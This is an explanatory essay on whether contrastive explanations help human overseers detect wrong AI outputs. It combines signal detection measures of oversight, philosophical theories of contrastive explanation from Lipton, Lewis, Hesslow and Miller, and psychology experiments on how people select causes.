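# Do contrastive explanations help people find errors in AI outputs?

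## Checking an AI's output and measuring how well it is done

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. People often want this kind of explanation when they ask why. Someone who asks why the 8.15 train is late today usually wants to know what is different about today, not everything that determines when trains arrive. Philosophers and psychologists have written about contrastive explanations for decades. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, borrowed the idea from them. One hope was that a person who can see why a system gave one answer rather than another might notice more often when the answer is wrong.

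An overseer is someone who must accept, reject or correct an AI's output, such as a diagnosis, a translated contract or a change to a computer program. The main part of the output is a recommendation, meaning the system's stated verdict, which may come with reasons or evidence. The overseer usually cannot look up the truth when deciding, and has to work from the recommendation, whatever accompanies it, and their own knowledge. They can make the mistake of accepting a wrong output, which is called overreliance, or of rejecting a right one, which is called underreliance.

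Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers such oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effectiveness depends on whether the human reliably detects errors. An explanation therefore has to help overseers accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, and it is not enough that they like it or feel well informed.

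### One patient and four kinds of explanation

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with a cough, a fever and shortness of breath. An AI system processes her notes and chest X-ray and recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia, a lung infection. The doctor on duty wonders about heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs. Nobody has yet raised a third possibility, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. All three conditions make people breathless, but doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with drugs that draw off fluid, and a lung clot with drugs that stop blood from clotting. It therefore matters whether the doctor is right to accept the AI's output.

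The simplest explanation the system could show her is one-sided, supporting only the AI's answer. It would list the findings that fit pneumonia: a cough, a fever, and a shadow in the lower right lung on the X-ray. Most explanations that accompany AI outputs are of this kind, which *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) calls "unilateral".

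The doctor only wants to know why the system chose pneumonia rather than heart failure. In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact (what happened or was chosen) and Q is the foil (the alternative for comparison). *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that people often leave the foil unspoken, so the doctor may ask "why pneumonia?" with heart failure in mind. A contrastive explanation cites what makes the difference between the fact and the foil. Here it might be that the patient has a fever and a shadow on only one side, whereas fluid from heart failure usually appears on both sides and brings no fever. The explanation leaves out the cough because patients with heart failure cough too.

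The explanation has to change if the foil is a clot instead of heart failure. A clot can also cause a shadow on one side and sometimes a mild fever, so neither finding does much to distinguish it from pneumonia. The thick yellow phlegm and the onset over several days might, since the symptoms of a clot tend to start suddenly. A doctor who has read only the comparison with heart failure hasn't learned how to tell pneumonia from a clot. If the patient does have a clot, the recommendation is wrong even if everything in that comparison is true.

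A two-sided explanation gives the arguments for and against a single answer. If the answer is pneumonia, the arguments for it might be fever, cough and a shadow on one lung, and the arguments against it might be a normal white-cell count and swollen ankles. The explanation need not name any other diagnosis. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls this format a contrastive dual explanation. The name can mislead anyone comparing studies, because arguments against pneumonia differ from reasons for preferring pneumonia to heart failure.

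Finally, a counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to change for the AI's output to change. For example, the system would have answered heart failure if the temperature had been normal and the shadow had been on both sides. This resembles a contrastive explanation, and *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* notes that the two are hard to tell apart when a system has only two possible outputs. The difference is clearer with three possible diagnoses. The smallest change to the input that changes the diagnosis from pneumonia might change it to a clot, and an accurate description of that change would not answer the doctor's question about heart failure.

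### Explaining the model and defending the answer

In any of these formats, a statement such as "The shadow is on one side only" could report what the system's calculation relied on, or it could give a reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes the question of how the system arrived at a prediction from the question of why we should believe the prediction is correct. Some authors reserve "explanation" for answers to the first question and "justification" for answers to the second. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification in this sense gives the reasons a decision is good and need not describe how it was made.

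An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the AI's output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing this by whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. If the system relied on the patient's fever, someone who knows this should be better at predicting its answer for an otherwise identical patient with a normal temperature. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes many other tests, not all of them equivalent. It also argues that faithfulness matters because a developer who wants to correct a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature will look in the wrong place if the explanation is unfaithful.

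The value of faithfulness is less obvious for an overseer. Suppose a system answered "pneumonia" largely because the X-ray came from a portable machine, and most patients X-rayed on portable machines in its training data had pneumonia. A faithful explanation would mention the machine, which is such a weak reason to diagnose pneumonia that it would alert the overseer to the problem. A fluent paragraph about fever and shadows would be a better argument for pneumonia but would hide the problem. A model can also rely on sensible findings, report them faithfully, and still be wrong about the patient. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes a general point about science, that a faithful explanation describes what the model computes, but this alone does not establish that the world works the same way, even when the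 model predicts well.

Language models will write a plausible explanation on request, whether or not it reflects how the answer was produced, so readers can easily mistake an argument about an answer for a record of the reasoning behind it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one model (DeepSeek R1) produced the answers and another (DeepSeek V3) wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations afterwards. Readers should not take those explanations, however good they are as arguments, as a record of R1's reasoning.

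### Why accuracy misleads

Studies usually test whether an explanation helps by comparing how often overseers reach the correct verdict with it and without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of them. Only 13 reported overreliance separately, and only 8 did so for underreliance.

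Accuracy is a misleading measure of checking when the AI is usually right. If the diagnostic system is right 90% of the time, a doctor who accepts every output without reading it scores 90% but catches no errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Justified or Just Convincing?* to motivate balanced verifiability, a measure that gives the AI's wrong answers as much weight as its right ones. The 90% figure is a little generous for this example, since *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* compared four AI systems on patients from one hospital and the best reached 86.5% at diagnosing heart failure.

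Two numbers describe an overseer's decisions more fully than one. Let H be the share of right outputs she accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs she accepts. F measures overreliance, and 1 − H measures underreliance. A perfect overseer has H = 1 and F = 0, while the doctor who accepts everything has H = 1 and F = 1.

Suppose overseer A accepts 95% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones, while overseer B accepts 80% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones. B catches half of the errors, compared with a fifth for A. But if 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, A reaches the right verdict on 855 + 20 = 875 of them and B on only 720 + 50 = 770. A is therefore more accurate, at 87.5% to 77%, though an overseer who accepted every output without reading it would score 90%. The ranking also depends on how often the AI is correct. With the same acceptance rates, A and B tie if the AI is correct two-thirds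 of the time, and B leads by 65% to 57.5% if it is correct half the time.

### Discrimination and threshold

Accuracy combines a person's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones with their general tendency to accept or reject outputs. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, and it applies wherever someone must sort cases into two kinds on uncertain evidence. Langer and colleagues propose it as the framework for studying human oversight.

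In the model behind it, each output leaves the overseer with some impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs seem sounder on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong outputs seem sounder than some correct ones. Plotted, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for correct outputs further to the right. The overseer sets a cut-off and accepts every output above it. H is the share of correct outputs that fall above the cut-off, and F is the share of wrong outputs that do.

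To get from these shares back to distances along the line one needs the function z. Take a standard bell curve, with its peak at zero and distances measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Then z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the peak, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the peak, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A spreadsheet will compute the rest. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas that matter:

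d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first, pronounced "d-prime", measures discrimination, which is how well the overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones, apart from any general tendency to accept. The second measures her threshold, which is how readily she accepts outputs of any kind. Both formulas follow from the picture. If the wrong-output curve peaks at 0, the right-output curve peaks at d′ and the cut-off is at k, then F, the share of wrong outputs above the cut-off, equals the share of a standard bell curve to the left of −k, so z(F) = −k. In the same way, z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the peaks. The unbiased cut-off is halfway between the peaks, at d′/2, and c is the actual cut-off minus the unbiased one, k − d′/2, which works out to the second formula. The overseer leans towards accepting if c is negative and towards rejecting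 if it is positive.

The table applies the formulas to the overseers above, for 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, and adds a third, C.

| Overseer | H | F | Errors caught (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | not defined |
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 20 | 45 | 87.5% | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 50 | 180 | 77% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
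| C | 0.95 | 0.50 | 50 | 45 | 90.5% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

A and B differ in their decision thresholds, but they tell correct outputs from incorrect ones almost equally well. The gap of 0.04 in d′ is far smaller than the sampling error of a study with a few hundred judgments.

An explanation can raise the number of errors caught merely by making people more suspicious. Suppose that A and B are the same doctor before and after the hospital adds an explanation to her screen. She now catches two and a half times as many errors, but a notice reading "be stricter" would have had the same effect. If her d′ stayed at 0.80 and she became strict enough to reject half of the wrong outputs, she would accept about 79% of the right ones, which is within a percentage point of B's rate. If the explanation had given her information she could use, she would have moved towards C, who catches as many errors as B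 and rejects no more right outputs than A.

More suspicion may still be useful. B catches 30 more errors than A but also rejects 135 more correct diagnoses, or 4.5 for each extra error caught. If missing a case of heart failure does more than 4.5 times the harm of a second look at a correct diagnosis, the hospital should prefer B. But it could get the same result more easily by changing its instructions.

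These measures also have weaknesses. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and an experiment that records only "accept" or "reject" cannot test this. Shares of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, which is a problem when each participant sees few wrong outputs. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases, for both right and wrong outputs, before calculating H and F. These weaknesses do not justify going back to accuracy. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, argues that percent correct also rests on a theory, and a less plausible one than d′ does. He gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same d′ of about 2.

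Studies also differ in which response they count as a hit, which affects the sign of c but not d′. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the error as the thing to detect, so a negative c means readiness to reject. In that study, five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They saw each recommendation either alone or with an account, in increasing detail, of how another AI had supposedly checked it. Detection of planted errors stayed between 99% and 100%. Rejection of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model but hardly changed in the two strongest. The result is a clear example of added text changing the threshold while the evidence stayed the same, though it doesn't show whether people would react the same way.

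*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) also found a shift in the threshold, this time in people. The 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with no help and others with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation were more likely to say the theme was present (c fell by 0.19, and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation), but d′ and accuracy did not differ significantly. Here d′ and c measure how participants answered the puzzle, and only indirectly how they treated the AI's advice.

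In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) define H and F as above and apply them to advice-taking in ten earlier datasets, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to detecting fake videos. They include only cases where the person's own judgment differed from the AI's, because accepting an answer you had already reached doesn't show that you can tell good advice from bad. In these cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a strong tendency to keep one's own first answer. Four of the datasets also included a total of sixteen conditions in which the AI's advice came with an explanation, and Berger and colleagues saw no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c across those conditions.

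## What it means to explain why this rather than that

Philosophers developed the theory of contrastive explanation to understand why some causes of an event explain it while others do not. Peter Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that a fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but normally only the spark explains it. One answer is that a why-question usually contains a comparison, and the comparison determines which causes are worth mentioning.

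### Unspoken alternatives

The best-known example is a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist reportedly asked him why he robbed banks, and he answered that banks were where the money was. The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Alan Garfinkel used the story in 1981 to argue that we never explain a state of affairs on its own, only against a definite range of alternatives. In *Contrastive Explanation*, the computer scientist Tim Miller suggests that Garfinkel was the first to make a full case for this idea, though Bas van Fraassen was arguing along the same lines at the time and credited an unpublished manuscript from 1974.

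In van Fraassen's account, such a question has a topic, P, and a contrast class, which contains P and the alternatives to it. Anyone who asks the question presupposes that P is true and that every other member of the class is false. A third part, the relation of relevance, specifies how a true statement must bear on the topic to be a good answer. In the hospital example, the topic is that the system answered "pneumonia". The contrast class might contain only pneumonia and heart failure, or it might also include a clot. Depending on the relation of relevance, a good answer might describe what produced the output or give evidence about the patient. Most of the difficulty lies in specifying that relation, so van Fraassen's scheme is more useful for telling questions apart than for telling good answers from bad ones.

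A short sentence can raise several why-questions. Khalifa gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. We would explain why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry very differently from why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

### Lewis on causal histories

David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash, for example, might result from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has causes of its own, and the history goes back at least as far as the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Nobody could give all of this information, so every explanation is partial, and people need ways to indicate which part they want.

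Adding "rather than" to a why-question asks for information about the actual causal history that would not also have been true of the alternative's history, had the alternative happened. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also one of the causes, but it does not answer the question because it would equally have been a cause of his going to any of the others.

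In the hospital example, breathlessness plays the same role as Lewis's fondness for trains. The system may well have given it weight in arriving at "pneumonia", but it would have done the same in arriving at "heart failure", so breathlessness doesn't explain why the system gave one answer rather than the other. The fever may explain it, if the system treats fever as a sign of pneumonia and not of heart failure.

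The system's output and the patient's illness are easy to confuse, but they have different causes. Pneumonia causes the fever, and the record of the fever in the patient's notes causes the system's output. Miller makes the same point about a program that identifies small creatures from pictures. A spider's genes make it a spider and also give it eight legs, but in the program the eight legs cause the answer "spider". For these theories to apply to the doctor's question, the fact P has to be that the system answered "pneumonia". An explanation of why the patient has pneumonia rather than heart failure would have to cite something like an infection.

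### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton thought Lewis's test for contrastive explanations was too easy to pass. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would still pass the test, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash but not of his going to Oxford. Yet it would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, since both had invited him.

Lipton therefore required an actual difference instead of a hypothetical one. Under his difference condition, explaining why P rather than Q means citing a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. The invitation from Monash meets this condition as long as Oxford did not send one too. Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method for discovering causes. Mill compared a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looked for a circumstance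 present only in the first. Lipton's main example has the same form. Smith has paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but not if both men had it.

The condition is easiest to apply to the hospital example if there are two patients. Suppose a second woman is also breathless, and the same system answered "heart failure" for her. Breathlessness helped cause the first woman's answer, but the condition rules it out because both women have it. If the second woman's temperature is normal, the first woman's fever has no counterpart in her case, so it can explain why the system answered "pneumonia" for the first woman but not for the second. If the second woman also has a fever, perhaps from an infected leg, the condition rules out fever too, and the explanation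 must cite something else, such as the shadow on only one side.

The doctor's question concerns only one patient, and Lipton admits that his condition is harder to apply to such cases. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer, where the temperature did not rise, to compare it with. Here we seem to need something closer to Lewis's question about what would have been different if the foil had happened. Lipton thought a fuller theory might combine the two ideas, but he did not develop one.

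He also left open what makes an absent event the "corresponding" one. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, discuss a related problem with explanations that cite an absence. A plant may die because its owner did not water it, but countless other people did not water it either. They propose a small amendment to the difference condition to settle which absences count. Diagnosis often depends on absences. A doctor may rule out an illness because she looked for a sign and did not find it, but the patient also lacks endless other signs that nobody would think of mentioning.

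Lipton also saw that real cases seldom contain only one difference. Several differences may favor the same outcome or opposing ones, and the difference condition does not specify how an explanation should treat them. This matters a good deal to an overseer, as discussed below.

### Normal conditions and the selection of causes

In the 1980s, Germund Hesslow used comparison to explain why people single out one cause as "the" cause. His example is a barn that burned down after someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and the lack of a sprinkler system. We call the cigarette the cause because we are comparing this barn with ordinary barns, which also contain oxygen and usually have dry hay and no sprinklers.

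Hesslow stated the idea in terms of an object a (the barn), a property E (burning down) and a reference class R (the barns we compare it with). As *Contrastive Explanation* sets out his account, a cause C is an adequate explanation if it meets two conditions:

1. For every object in R, if C had been true of it, E would have been true of it too.
2. If C had not been true of a, E would not have been true of a.

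Oxygen meets the second condition, since the barn would not have burned without it, but it fails the first, because the other barns have oxygen and are still standing. The cigarette meets both, if we assume it would have set fire to any of the other barns.

Which cause we select as the explanation depends on the reference class. If we compare the barn with others where people also smoke but the hay is damp, the dryness of the hay explains the fire. If we compare it with an airless chamber, the oxygen explains it. The reference class is usually whatever the questioner regards as normal, which Hesslow allowed could mean what is statistically common, how the same object was earlier, what a theory treats as the default, what the questioner expected or what ought to have happened. A doctor who asks why the system answered "pneumonia" may be comparing this patient with the last ten breathless patients,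 or the system's answer with the diagnosis she had already reached.

This is a problem for anyone who wants explanations to expose faults. In the earlier example, the flawed model relied on the fact that the X-ray came from a portable machine. If the doctor asks why this patient's result differs from those of other patients on the ward, and all of them had their X-rays taken on portable machines, a correct contrastive explanation would leave the machine out because, like the oxygen, it is common to all the cases. The explanation would mention the machine only if some of the comparison patients had been X-rayed on a fixed one.

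The choice of comparison depends on the questioner's interests, but once she has made it, which causes make the difference is a question of fact. According to Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, most philosophers since Mill have thought that selection can only be explained pragmatically. She proposes instead that the right selection comes from a trade-off between abstraction and stability, which would give a principled answer that does not depend on anyone's interests. The next section covers experiments on how people actually select causes.

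### Is "P rather than Q" just "P and not Q"?

Dennis Temple objected in 1988 that contrastive questions are ordinary why-questions, because asking why P rather than Q is the same as asking why P and not Q. One way to develop this idea is to explain P and then note that P excludes Q. For example, one could explain why a system answered "pneumonia" and then add that it did not answer "heart failure" because it gives only one answer.

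Lipton has two replies to this. The first is that the foil often makes a difference even when P excludes every foil equally. Suppose Johnson wins a race against Christie and Williams, which excludes a win by either of them. If the race was held at high altitude, where Johnson runs especially well, that may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. The second reply is that sometimes P does not exclude Q at all. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too, so even a complete explanation of Smith's illness would not explain why Jones is healthy.

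Miller also argues that we can answer a contrastive question without knowing everything that caused the outcome. Suppose a program has identified a picture as a bee, and all we know about the picture is that the insect has four wings. We can't give every cause of the answer "bee", but we can say why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", because its model of a fly has two wings. If answering the contrastive question meant explaining both halves of the conjunction "bee and not fly", we would need to know more.

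A defender of Temple could answer that this sets too high a standard for ordinary explanations. If every explanation is partial, as Lewis holds, then the number of wings can partly explain why the program answered "bee" and not "fly", and the contrast adds nothing that a plain question couldn't provide. I think the objection succeeds only against a strong claim, not a modest one.

Temple may be right that contrastive explanations consist of the same causal facts as plain ones, but the foil still affects which of those facts to give. "It has six legs" and "it has four wings" are equally partial explanations of the answer "bee", but only the number of wings helps someone who expected "fly".

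A related objection is that some explanations involve no contrast. A person may wonder why copper burns green without having red or yellow in mind. This is evidence against the claim that all explanation is contrastive, but designers of AI systems need only the weaker claim that overseers often have a particular alternative in mind.

### Foils that could also have happened

"Rather than" suggests that only one of two things could have happened, but Smith and Jones could both have had paresis. Lipton explains this by treating Jones as a stand-in for the possibility that Smith stayed healthy. We want to know what would have been different about Smith in that case, but we cannot observe it, so we look at someone similar who did stay healthy.

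Like Lipton, Petri Ylikoski treats the second case as a surrogate for a claim about the first, but he and Lipton disagree about whether genuine contrasts can be compatible. Ylikoski distinguishes more sharply between two questions. One compares what happened with an imagined alternative in the same process, and there the fact and the foil must be incompatible. The other compares two things that both happened, in different processes. On his analysis, in Smith's case we are explaining why Smith has paresis rather than being free of it like Jones, and those two states exclude each other.

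A comparison with an actual case also makes a vague question more definite. If we ask only why India had a famine one year, we haven't said whether the alternative is that the rains came or that the government had stored enough food. If we ask why there was a famine that year rather than in other years when reserves were just as low, we hold the lack of reserves fixed, and the drought explains the famine. The lack of reserves explains the famine if we instead compare India with other countries that had a drought, because the drought is then held fixed. Lipton notes that the comparison holds every similarity fixed, including those the questioner doesn't know about. A doctor who compares two patients can therefore ask a precise question without listing everything they have in common.

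### When the outcome is partly chance

Lewis thought that chance outcomes have no contrastive explanation. The same history that led to the actual outcome would have led to the other one, so there is no difference to cite. He still allowed plain explanations of chance events, since they have causes. His view applies to language models, which commonly generate words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question. If a model answers "pneumonia" on one run and "heart failure" on the next from identical notes, then on Lewis's view nothing in the notes explains why the first run produced "pneumonia" rather than "heart failure".

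Christopher Hitchcock argued in 1999 that this position is unstable, and that anyone who accepts explanations of chance events should accept contrastive ones too. On his approach, someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" assumes that one of the two happened, and a factor helps to answer the question if it changes the odds between them. Suppose that breathlessness raises the chances of the system answering "pneumonia" and "heart failure" from 10% to 30% each, and lowers the chances of other diagnoses. The odds between the two are still even, so breathlessness doesn't explain the contrast. If a fever then moves the chances to 54% and 6%, the odds become nine to one, so the fever does explain the contrast, even though the system could still have answered "heart failure".

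Hitchcock's treatment suits AI systems better, since their designers usually want to know what made an answer more likely. But it explains only an answer's probability. If the system gives the answer that had a 6% probability, the fever cannot explain why, and there may be no explanation except that unlikely things sometimes happen.

### Miller's version for AI

Miller brought these ideas to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own sense of what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what ordinary users will find useful. Among his main conclusions are that people look for contrastive explanations, that they expect a selection of causes instead of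 a complete list, and that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person.

His argument for contrast has two parts. First, people tend to ask why when something surprises them, so the foil shows the explainer what they expected and what they may not know. Second, explaining a difference usually takes fewwords than giving a full explanation. If a program identifies a picture as a crow, a full explanation would mention the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why it didn't answer "magpie" already knows that it is a bird, and needs to hear only about things like the magpie's white markings. Both parts concern how well an explanation fits the question, and whether it also helps people spot wrong answers is an empirical matter.

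*Contrastive Explanation* turns the difference condition into a formal definition. It uses structural causal models, which represent a system as a set of variables and a rule for how each depends on others. Miller's running example is the program for identifying small creatures, which works from this simplified table and answers "unknown" if a picture matches none of the rows:

| Answer | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
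|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The definition builds on an existing one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. For them, a set of values is an actual cause of an event if the values and the event both occurred, if the event would not have occurred with different values while certain other variables stayed as they were, and if no smaller set would do. Miller calls any part of an actual cause a partial cause. A contrastive cause is then a pair: the values that some variables actually had, and other values for the same variables. The pair has to meet five conditions:

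1. The actual values are a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the other values would be a partial cause of the foil.
4. The actual values and the other values have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The fourth is the difference condition. If the fact is "bee" and the foil is "fly", the two contrastive causes are the stinger, which a fly would not have, and the four wings, because a fly would have two. The six legs are a cause of the answer "bee", but they fail the condition because they would also have been a cause of "fly".

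Removing the stinger would not be enough to change the answer to "fly", because a creature with four wings and no stinger matches no row and the program would output "unknown". The number of wings would have to change too. A single contrastive cause can therefore be a true answer to the question even if changing it alone would not produce the foil. Hesslow's first condition is stricter, since it requires that the cause would have produced the effect in the comparison cases. Miller proves that his contrastive causes, taken together, satisfy a version of that requirement.

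In this framework, whether a cause counts as an explanation depends on what the listener already knows. A doctor who has just taken a patient's temperature learns nothing new about the patient from hearing that he has a fever, though she may learn that the system relied on it.

Miller, following Ylikoski's distinction, also defines a "bi-factual" question about pairs of actual cases: why did the system answer P this time but Q last time? This covers the two women in neighbouring beds, as well as a hospital that updates its software and gets a different answer from the same notes. Miller cites a study in which some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis, and he knew of no work in explainable AI that dealt with such questions.

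*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), a later paper relevant to Temple's objection, shows that one can build Miller's definition from any definition of ordinary explanation. To do so, one takes a partial explanation of the fact and requires every value in it to differ from its counterpart for the foil. This makes the idea simpler, but it also makes contrastive explanation depend on ordinary explanation, so any fault in the chosen definition will carry over.

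### What a true answer leaves open

None of these theories implies that a correct answer to "why P rather than Q?" is a reason to believe P. The question assumes that P is true, and here P is that the system answered "pneumonia", not that the patient has it. If someone had uploaded the wrong patient's X-ray, it could still be true that the system answered "pneumonia" rather than "heart failure" because the shadow was on one side.

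A correct answer also doesn't have to weigh the case for the foil. Suppose the patient has swollen ankles, which the system counted in favour of heart failure, but the fever outweighed them. The fever caused the output and makes a difference between the two answers, so it satisfies the difference condition. The swollen ankles did not cause the output, so an explanation can meet the condition without mentioning them, even though they may be the best reason to think the system is wrong. Lipton left this problem of opposing differences unsolved. A doctor who hears only about the fever will not know that the system counted anything in favour of heart failure.

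The explanation does give her two things to check: whether the patient has a fever, and whether fever is a good way to tell pneumonia from heart failure. How much she gains depends on whether she checks them and knows enough to judge the results.

Lipton illustrates a practical use of contrastive explanation with his car, which is belching black smoke for reasons he wants to understand. A complete list of causes would not help much, because many of them also keep the car running, and removing one might only stop the engine. It is more useful to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Lipton can ask this because he can see the smoke. The doctor would likewise learn most from hearing why the system had gone wrong on this patient rather than working properly, but she cannot ask that until she knows it has gone wrong.

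## How people select and use explanations

A theory of contrastive explanation can define a good answer to a why-question, but it can't establish whether people give such answers or benefit from them. Psychologists have studied both questions, mostly in experiments without AI. Some results suggest that a contrast should help an overseer find errors, while others suggest that it could make a wrong answer easier to accept.

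### Explaining as a kind of conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton treats an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the speaker tries to supply information the listener lacks. What the listener needs to know depends on the contrast they have in mind, as in the story about Willie Sutton. Hilton (1991) adds that explanations follow the rules of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, so they should be informative, relevant, clear and probably true.

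Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people pick out an "abnormal condition" as the cause, like the cigarette in Hesslow's barn. An older theory held that people look for whatever regularly accompanies the effect. *Attribution in Conversational Context* found that speakers changed their explanation of the same event depending on what they believed the enquirer already knew about it, which supports the abnormal-condition theory. Oddly, people high in self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to the company, did this no more than others, and if anything less.

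A colleague would leave out what a doctor already knows, but an AI system that shows every doctor the same findings can't do that.

### What listeners infer from the chosen cause

People do not always choose the abnormal cause. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg showed 154 people one of two animated scenes. In one scene, balls A and B each had to pass a barrier to reach ball E. One barrier stopped a ball 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got past, and E rolled through a gate. In the other scene, two employees walked into an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Participants then chose which ball or employee was the reason for what happened.

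For some participants, the outcome required both causes, and 89% of them chose the abnormal one, meaning the ball that was unlikely to get past or the employee who should have stayed away. For the others, either cause was enough, and only 32% chose the abnormal one. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think people pick the cause that deserves blame, and others think they pick the one most worth changing.

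The same participants then inferred how likely a cause had been from another person's choice of explanation. They read that Ben had watched a similar scene and had said, for example, that E went through the gate because ball A got past its barrier. They knew whether the outcome required both balls, but not which barrier ball A had faced. On a scale from 0 (ball A was certainly the one likely to get past) to 100 (certainly the unlikely one), answers across the two scenes averaged 85 when the outcome required both balls and 41 when either was enough.

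A second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the problem. The participants now knew whether Ben had named the abnormal cause, and had to judge whether the outcome required both causes. On a scale where 100 meant that it certainly did, they averaged 74 if he had named the abnormal cause and 27 if he had named the normal one. Kirfel and colleagues compared these averages with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. When choosing for themselves, 87% of participants had named the abnormal cause if the outcome required both, and 33% if either was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the outcome required both causes, given that Ben named the abnormal one, is

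0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

This is very close to the average of 74. The paper predicts 27.5% for the normal cause, which also seems to match, but that figure is just 100% minus 72.5%. The rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 16%, so people drew a weaker conclusion than they could have. The direction of both inferences is still clear, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reproduces it with a mathematical model of a listener who considers what a sensible speaker would have said.

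Listeners seem to assume that the speaker chooses causes as they would themselves. In the second experiment, 80 participants had named the abnormal cause when the outcome required both causes and the normal cause when either was enough. Their answers differed by 59 points depending on which cause Ben named, compared with 31 points among people who had named the same kind of cause both times.

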